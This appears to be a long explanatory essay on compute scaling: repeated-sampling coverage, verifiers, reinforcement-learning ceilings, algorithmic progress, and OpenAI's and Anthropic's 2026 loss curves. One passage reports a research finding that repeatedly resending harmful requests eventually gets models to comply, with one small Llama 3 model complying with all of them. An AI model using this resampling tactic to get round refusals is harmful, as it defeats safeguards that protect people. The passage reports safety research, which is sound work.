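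In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero programs on the games Connect Four and Pentago. In both games, playing strength rose in proportion to training compute to the power 0.55, on a scale where a player twice as strong as its opponent wins twice as many points as it loses. This equals a gain of 220 Elo points (400 × 0.55) for each tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Jones's slope. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. In Connect Four, ratings rose steadily with network size until the programs came within about 10 points of a perfect player. The networks' loss on positions that a game-solving program had analysed was a poor predictor of how strength would grow.

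### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem each time it tries, and its attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and fifty give 99.5%. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance of complete failure by 0.9, so the failure rate on a single problem falls exponentially.

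A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, and the average over them can behave quite differently. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

For large k this is a power law, in which ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. The table compares such a benchmark with one where p is 50% for every problem.

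| Attempts | Unsolved, all problems equally hard | Unsolved, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | almost none | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.1% |

The model gets the same score on both benchmarks with a single attempt. With repeated attempts on the mixed benchmark, it soon solves the easy problems, and most of those left have a tiny chance of being solved on any one attempt.

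*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Let p be the chance of solving a problem in one attempt. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share still unsolved after k attempts eventually falls as k^(−b). The researchers checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that testers repeatedly tried to get commercial and open models to fulfil. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the averages mostly followed power laws. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, which complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts. It had no group of requests with a very low chance of success per attempt, so its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

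The spread of success rates across problems therefore helps predict what more attempts will bring. On simulated data, Schaeffer and colleagues used this spread to estimate the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method, which fits a line to the averages. But they have to assume a shape for the part of the spread that nobody can measure, because after 1,000 failures, a problem that needs 10,000 attempts looks the same as one the model will never solve.

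*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the source of the mathematics results, gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B went from 0.02% coverage with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system limited to one attempt solved 43% at the time. A simple formula fitted most of the curves of coverage against number of attempts, but it fitted badly on formal mathematical proofs. More attempts did not help the Pythia models on the programming problems, where they all still had zero coverage after 10,000.

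The extra attempts could also be cheap. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is right. Tests can check software, and a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof, but ordinary mathematics questions have no such check. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 on a set of such questions, the coverage of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then selected answers by majority vote or with a reward model, a second network trained to judge answers. With the best of these methods, the share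 of questions answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Voting fails on hard problems because a wrong answer can be more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

An imperfect checker also limits the gains from making more attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. From 1,000 attempts it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 9% chance of being right, and that chance is the same with 100,000 attempts.

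Even software tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave different results when run repeatedly on the same code. They also examined 122 programming contest problems and found that the tests for 35 of them rejected some solutions listed as correct.

### Longer chains of reasoning

A model that reasons at length can try an approach, find a mistake and start again within a single answer. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two graphs of accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale in both. The points in each graph lay close to a straight line.

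In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord found that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. He found nearly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract visual puzzles. The gains must slow before long, because at this rate a model at 80% would reach 100% with less than five times the compute.

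Other combinations of model, method and test gave different, often worse, slopes or levelled off below 80%. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) accounts for such bends with a more flexible formula and reports accurate extrapolations of the error rate on a mathematics test as the chain of reasoning gets longer.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy, even in models that usually benefit from it. In 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues published a set of tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. One task only required counting an apple and an orange, but the question also contained irrelevant probabilities. Claude models became more distracted by these details the longer they reasoned. The researchers designed the tasks to expose failures of this kind, so the results do not show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

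### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

The largest public study of reinforcement learning compute for language models is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and described the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

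R is the share of attempts that succeed after training compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve.

In an invented example, a model starts at 25% and has a ceiling of 65%, with C_mid at 5,000 GPU-hours and B at 1.7.

| GPU-hours | Success rate | Straight line through the first three |
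|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 34% | 34% |
| 5,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 56% |
| 20,000 | 62% | 66% |
| 40,000 | 64% | 77% |

The first three results give no hint of a ceiling. Someone who stopped there would expect each doubling to add another 11 points.

In their main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and held back 1,000 problems to measure its progress. They fitted an S-curve to the results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the curve closely, and the model levelled off near 65%, against a fitted ceiling of 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same early results gave a ceiling of 100%. Leaving out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74% but left the S-curve's at 64.5%. They also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, and the curve they fitted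 to its first 16,000 GPU-hours still matched its results at 45,000.

This is good evidence of predictability over a short range. The main forecast covered a doubling of compute, whereas Marin's forecast for its Delphi model covered a 300-fold increase. The held-back problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In some runs that used few problems per update, scores on other tests stopped improving while scores on the held-back problems kept rising.

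The ceiling depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling, so short runs can favor a recipe that would do worse with more training. Some recipes became unstable, including the one Khatri and colleagues started with, which broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. As in pretraining, smooth curves depend on careful tuning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that some of this tuning is predictable, since the best model size, batch size and learning rate followed power laws in compute.

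Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line, both against the logarithm of compute, to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two formulas were almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

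The returns from reinforcement learning depend partly on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted how many puzzles it would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. As the compute budget grew, the best share to devote to reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for models with 20 million parameters. Most runs were too short to reveal a ceiling on performance, so Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines and did not estimate a ceiling.

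Reinforcement learning may improve a model partly by helping it solve on the first attempt problems that it could already solve within many attempts. In Shen and colleagues' larger models, training raised the success rate of single attempts but hardly changed the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues often found that training lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that one model rarely solved before training, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Whether reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends on the model, the training problems and the test.

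### Are the returns worth the cost?

Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves performance regularly, but that developers will soon be unable to afford the compute it requires. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, half the slope of the graph for inference compute. At these rates, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, but only 100 times as much for inference. A later OpenAI graph, which covers o1 and its successor o3, fits this estimate: accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. After ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 used about a third as many tokens to reach the same scores.

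While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, scaling it up took little extra compute. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only about 9%. In July 2025, however, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and later tenfold increases multiply it by nearly ten. Ord concluded in November 2025 that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which increases the compute needed each time the model is used.

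Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. He assumed that a hundredfold increase in training is worth a thousandfold increase in inference, citing Jones's Hex results and a 2023 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. But Jones found that a tenfold increase in training is worth a fifteenfold increase in inference, so a hundredfold increase is worth only 225-fold. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would have to grow by 225², or about 50,000-fold. That is a twentieth of Ord's figure but still far too expensive, so his conclusion holds.

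The evidence for the slope is a bigger weakness. Ord's training curves come from two models by one company on one mathematics competition, and the comparisons with GPT-5 rely on a guess about how much reinforcement learning it received. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data thin and adds that the cost of reaching any level of ability falls quickly. Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but the loss curve that OpenAI has since published falls much faster from February 2026.

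In another essay, Ord asked whether AI agents are becoming more expensive relative to people. The answer depends on whether their costs grow faster than their time horizons, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that a model completes half the time. If both triple each year, an agent's cost stays the same multiple of a person's. Using a graph from METR, Ord found the budget at which more spending stopped extending each model's time horizon, then divided that budget by the horizon to get an hourly cost. He saw moderate evidence that these hourly costs were rising exponentially.

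Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, disagrees. Its post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons that spending per task can rise. Models may use more compute on tasks of the same size, or they may do larger tasks. If one model does a one-hour task for $1 and its successor does a two-hour task for $2, spending per task has doubled, but both models cost the same fraction of what a person would be paid for the same work. Only a rise in that fraction would suggest that progress depends on spending that cannot continue. The post's graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which kind of growth took place.

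A second analysis on Redwood Research's blog multiplies the number of tokens in each of METR's test runs by public prices and compares the result with the cost of human labour. Successful runs on tasks near a model's time horizon cost about 3% as much as human labour, with no upward trend from older to newer models. The time horizon doubled about every three months whether the analysis allowed unlimited spending or capped it at 1/32 of the human cost.

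The two sides get different answers from METR's data partly because they calculate hourly cost differently. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 per task for a time horizon in that range, because successes on much longer and more expensive tasks help raise the horizon. Dividing the cost of a long task by the length of a shorter one overstates the hourly cost.

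Redwood's method has the opposite bias, since models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. When the analysis included failed runs, costs rose noticeably for o1 and o3 but still showed no upward trend across models. The lack of an upward trend is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 3%.

Redwood's data are good evidence against the claim that recent agents improved mainly by spending more relative to what a human would cost. They don't address Ord's argument about training, because the price of running an agent doesn't show how much reinforcement learning went into the model. Agents could remain cheap to use while each new generation becomes far more expensive to train.

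## How much recent progress comes from compute, and how much from better methods?

When a new model beats an old one, its developer may have used more training compute, better methods, or both. Researchers call the improvement in methods algorithmic progress, which covers network designs, optimisers and the choice of training text. They often combine it with compute in a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

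A newer method's efficiency gain, or compute multiplier, is how many times as much compute the older method would need to match its performance. If the gain is four and a developer also uses ten times as much compute as before, effective compute grows fortyfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for log 10 / log 40, or 62%, of the progress.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from capability scores in two ways. It measures how much less compute later models needed to reach a given score, and how much scores rose among models trained with about the same compute. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a rough guess that algorithmic progress makes up 60% to 80% of all AI progress. A single percentage like this makes sense only if better methods help small and large models equally.

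### Methods that help large models more

Many methods don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls a method scale-dependent if its benefit grows with training compute. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design is worth 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times the compute in a run of 10²⁵. Effective compute, measured by what the old design would need, is then:

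| Training compute | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

A developer who goes from a small run with the old design to a large run with the new one gains a factor of 400,000. If we change the design first and then add compute, the design contributes a factor of 1.1, which is under 1% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If we add the compute first, the design contributes a factor of four, or 11%. Both orders are valid, and they differ by a factor of about 3.6 that appears only when the design and the compute both change, so neither accounts for it alone.

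The gain from better algorithms seems to depend heavily on how much compute is used. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the innovations from those years in small models and, with figures from other studies, could account for a factor of less than 100. Most of the rest came from the change from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with compute. Algorithmic progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the 22,000-fold estimate suggests.

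Gundlach and colleagues identify the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's as another scale-dependent improvement, because it saves a larger share of the compute in larger training runs. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about 1.6 times the compute that a well-balanced model would have needed for the same loss. If OpenAI had then trained a model with a hundred times as much compute and kept to Kaplan's exponents, it would have used nearly five times what was necessary. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch reduces the compute needed by less than a factor of ten across much of the range in current use, assuming that developers followed Kaplan's advice before Chinchilla and Chinchilla's afterwards.

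In Patel and Han's experiment, better training recipes were equivalent to only 3.7 times the compute. But they trained at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where a recipe whose benefit grows with scale would show little of that benefit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not check for such effects because it had too few suitable models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute.

Davidson gives another example with invented numbers to show how a company might measure its own progress. In 2025 it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods implies that they would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company trains a model with its 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might need just 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of 2.5. The lower figure is the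 right one for estimating how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks the two usually differ little, because he expects companies to compare their methods every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish both figures, which would show how much they differ.

### The loss curves

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released data that had not been public before, while debating whether companies should limit development based on loss. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures on 22 November. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, about 0.76. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 40% and GPT-6.2 Astra 47%. An unreleased model from November had reached 0.732, or 48%, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*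 (2026).

Cotra and Denain fitted two slopes for METR, 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, in about two and a half to four months. At the earlier rate, it would take between one and a half and two and a half years. The sevenfold acceleration is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

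GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 16% lower than GPT-4o's, which was 0.904. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, a 16% cut takes about 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI could have used ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient, or three times the compute with methods ten times as efficient, and the loss curve would look the same. This estimate is rough, partly because the exponent comes from different text. Accounting for the irreducible loss, which the calculation ignores, would make the required increase larger.

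Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Loss fell 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2 and 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The two companies' curves are in different units and based on different text, so their levels are not comparable. Using percentages removes the difference in units but not the difference in text.

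Whether Anthropic's curve turns sharply downwards in 2026, as 机器之心 describes it, depends on which models one counts. The loss fell by 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. If the second period ends with the unreleased November model instead, the rate is 0.043. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the graph plots released models at their release dates, perhaps months after training, while an unreleased model has had no such delay. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit. According to Techkoll, METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

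### Equal loss, unequal ability

To compare loss with ability, both METR and Anthropic used versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that each model has an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b, and that the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from many models' results, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. As with Elo ratings, the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

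Anthropic's version adds internal benchmarks. 机器之心 lists these scores from Kaplan's post:

| Model | Loss on its developer's text | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |

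OpenAI's models gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and the three Sonnet models gained over 10 points. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

Part of the 22-point gain comes from additional compute rather than better methods. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and both models use more inference compute per question than GPT-4o does. Pretraining loss does not measure the effect of this additional compute, and an analyst who counted only pretraining compute would wrongly attribute the whole gain to algorithmic progress.

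Ivanov's study of open models gives a rough estimate of how much progress is not explained by lower loss. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models (95% range 35% to 75%). If pretraining compute improves a model only by lowering its loss, larger pretraining runs can explain at most about half of these models' progress, and probably less, because better methods also lower the loss.

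The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but the ECI did not speed up to match. The best ECI score reported by Epoch AI rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate was about 15 points a year in both periods. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, which could hide a modest acceleration but not a sevenfold one.

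Techkoll describes an explanation that Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR proposed on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long output, and capability indexes let them write as much as they need. OpenAI may have spent 2024 and 2025 mostly improving the use of long outputs, which raised scores while the loss stayed flat, and then improved pretraining. The ECI could then rise steadily through both periods even though the loss curve bends sharply. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits the flat losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it requires that the gains from longer outputs slowed at about the time the loss began to fall.

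### Could the bend be an artefact?

Both loss curves leave out compute, and OpenAI's may not measure pretraining progress correctly. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, who had studied the returns to reinforcement learning, suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out text.

OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase. If it trained its recent models on a larger share of code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the training mix as an unglamorous choice that may still bring gains. Ivanov tested this objection on the open models by measuring their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The three losses correlated strongly, and his main result changed little whichever one he used. This makes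 the objection less worrying, though he could not run the same check on OpenAI's models or its private code.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. Suppose the new tokens are 5% longer on average and OpenAI did not correct for it. A model that predicts the text as well as before would then have a 5% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 in the old units, so the flat stretch after GPT-4 would have been a steady improvement, and the acceleration in 2026 would look smaller by comparison. But this cannot explain the fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again in between.

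### Training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

On the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, his co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. This is surprisingly little, because the compute used in leading training runs had been growing roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a company that started from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ by 2026, 13 times the limit McCandlish gave.

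According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has been so fast that it is now the main driver of growth in capabilities. As a result, he says, total training compute is a far worse guide to a model's ability than the model's loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

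McCandlish's figure is good evidence that single training runs have grown less than outsiders thought, but much weaker evidence that compute in general matters less. If a company uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, the smaller model benefits from compute that its own run doesn't include. The experiments that produced the better methods also used compute. A company with a hundredth of Anthropic's computing capacity might be able to do a single run with those methods, but it could not have found them in the same way.

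It is also unclear which models the statement covers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about the compute behind large models, replied that "most" allows for exceptions. He thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the models that used less would mainly be earlier versions of Opus, which were at the frontier when they came out.

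Nesov adds that the disclosure does not specify the type of FLOP. Developers can train with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and chips usually perform 8-bit operations twice as fast. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. He now thinks they were smaller and trained in 16-bit arithmetic on about half as many chips as he had assumed.

Even if Nesov is right about the exceptions, better methods probably played a large part. He considers the possibility that training Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 15 times GPT-4's estimated compute. If compute had grown fourfold a year from 2023, it would have increased about 64 times. He also guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 multiplied effective compute by about three. If so, a company could now match Fable 5 with 10²⁶ FLOP.

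### When did progress speed up?

Sudden accelerations in the ECI trend can also hint at causes if they coincide with a known change in compute or methods. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started building reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully with four measures. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots off to infinity, to the early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months, repeating this as they added more data. For three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating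 curves did almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work. It also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other. It is therefore impossible to tell from the trend alone how much of the speed-up came from new methods and how much from new uses of compute.

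Anthropic's models also began improving faster in late 2025, but the size of the speedup depends heavily on where one places the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's own estimates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The larger figure rests on about two months of data, in which the score rose roughly eight points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Later models have not kept up that pace. From Fable 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic's score rose at about 23 points a year, or 39 if the unreleased November model is the end point.

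In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist doubts the common view that this break happened because Anthropic's researchers had begun to rely on AI coding agents. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models then set the frontier, and Anthropic's trend showed nothing similar. Over a year later, the slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled, much as OpenAI's had. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, the simplest explanation may be that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's break, since the agents of 2024 were too weak.

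This argument explains why the two breaks look alike, but it is hard to reconcile with the table of equal losses above. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained nearly eight points over its predecessor by February 2025 with no change in loss, which suggests that reinforcement learning was already improving Anthropic's models well before the break. The gain may have been too small or too early to change the trend.

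dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph of Anthropic's scores and prefers a mixture of causes. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, so its arrival could have produced a single jump. METR's analysis had counted against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits the data quite well. The jump would then be mostly a return to compute, and the steeper slope could come from using Mythos inside the company to speed up research. Anthropic's loss curve gives this account some support, because the loss fell 10% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, and reinforcement learning alone would hardly have changed it.

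METR saw more of the evidence when it wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

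## Are the returns to compute diminishing?

Better methods may explain much of recent progress, but developers still have to decide whether more compute is worth buying. In the ordinary economic sense, returns diminish when each extra unit of input brings less than the one before, and by that standard the returns to compute have always diminished. If every doubling of speed adds 100 Elo points to a chess program, going from 10,000 positions a second to 20,000 brings the same gain as going from 100,000 to 200,000, though the second increase is ten times as large. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on gwern.net, suggests that people who complain of diminishing returns should use a stricter definition, under which models now do worse than the known power law predicts.

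### What equal improvements cost

Under a pure power law, each further cut of the same size in loss requires multiplying compute by a larger factor than the last. These factors grow much faster if the loss has a floor. This table shows the factors for three successive cuts of 0.1, first with Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 and no floor, then with the corrected Chinchilla formula, which has a floor of 1.82.

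| Loss | Compute without a floor | Compute with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.22 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.12 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2.02 | 6.6 | 47 |
| 1.92 | 18 | 2,200 |

If the first model cost $1 million to train, the other three would cost about $5 million, $47 million and $2.2 billion under the formula with a floor. No amount of compute could achieve a fourth step, because that would bring the loss down to the floor. The returns are regular, since anyone who knew the formula could have predicted all of these costs. Whether the third step is worth the money depends on what people can do with a model with a loss of 1.92 that they could not do with one at 2.02.

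### Five fields with the same pattern

Other fields show the same pattern as language models. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses historical records from five fields to compare performance with the computing power in use.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
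| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather prediction | 18 to 22 | about ⅓ °F less error | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In every field, steady gains took exponentially more computing power. At the rate in the table, making temperature forecasts one degree more accurate takes about a thousand times as much computing power. The computing power of the US weather agency, NOAA, grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

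This kind of progress was affordable because computers kept getting cheaper. If the price of compute halves every two years, the same money buys ten times as much after less than seven years. Thompson and colleagues warn that as hardware improves more slowly, the cost of each further gain will rise almost as fast as the compute it needs. Some gains would still be worth buying. The researchers cite estimates that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy and that an offshore oil well costs $650 million on average.

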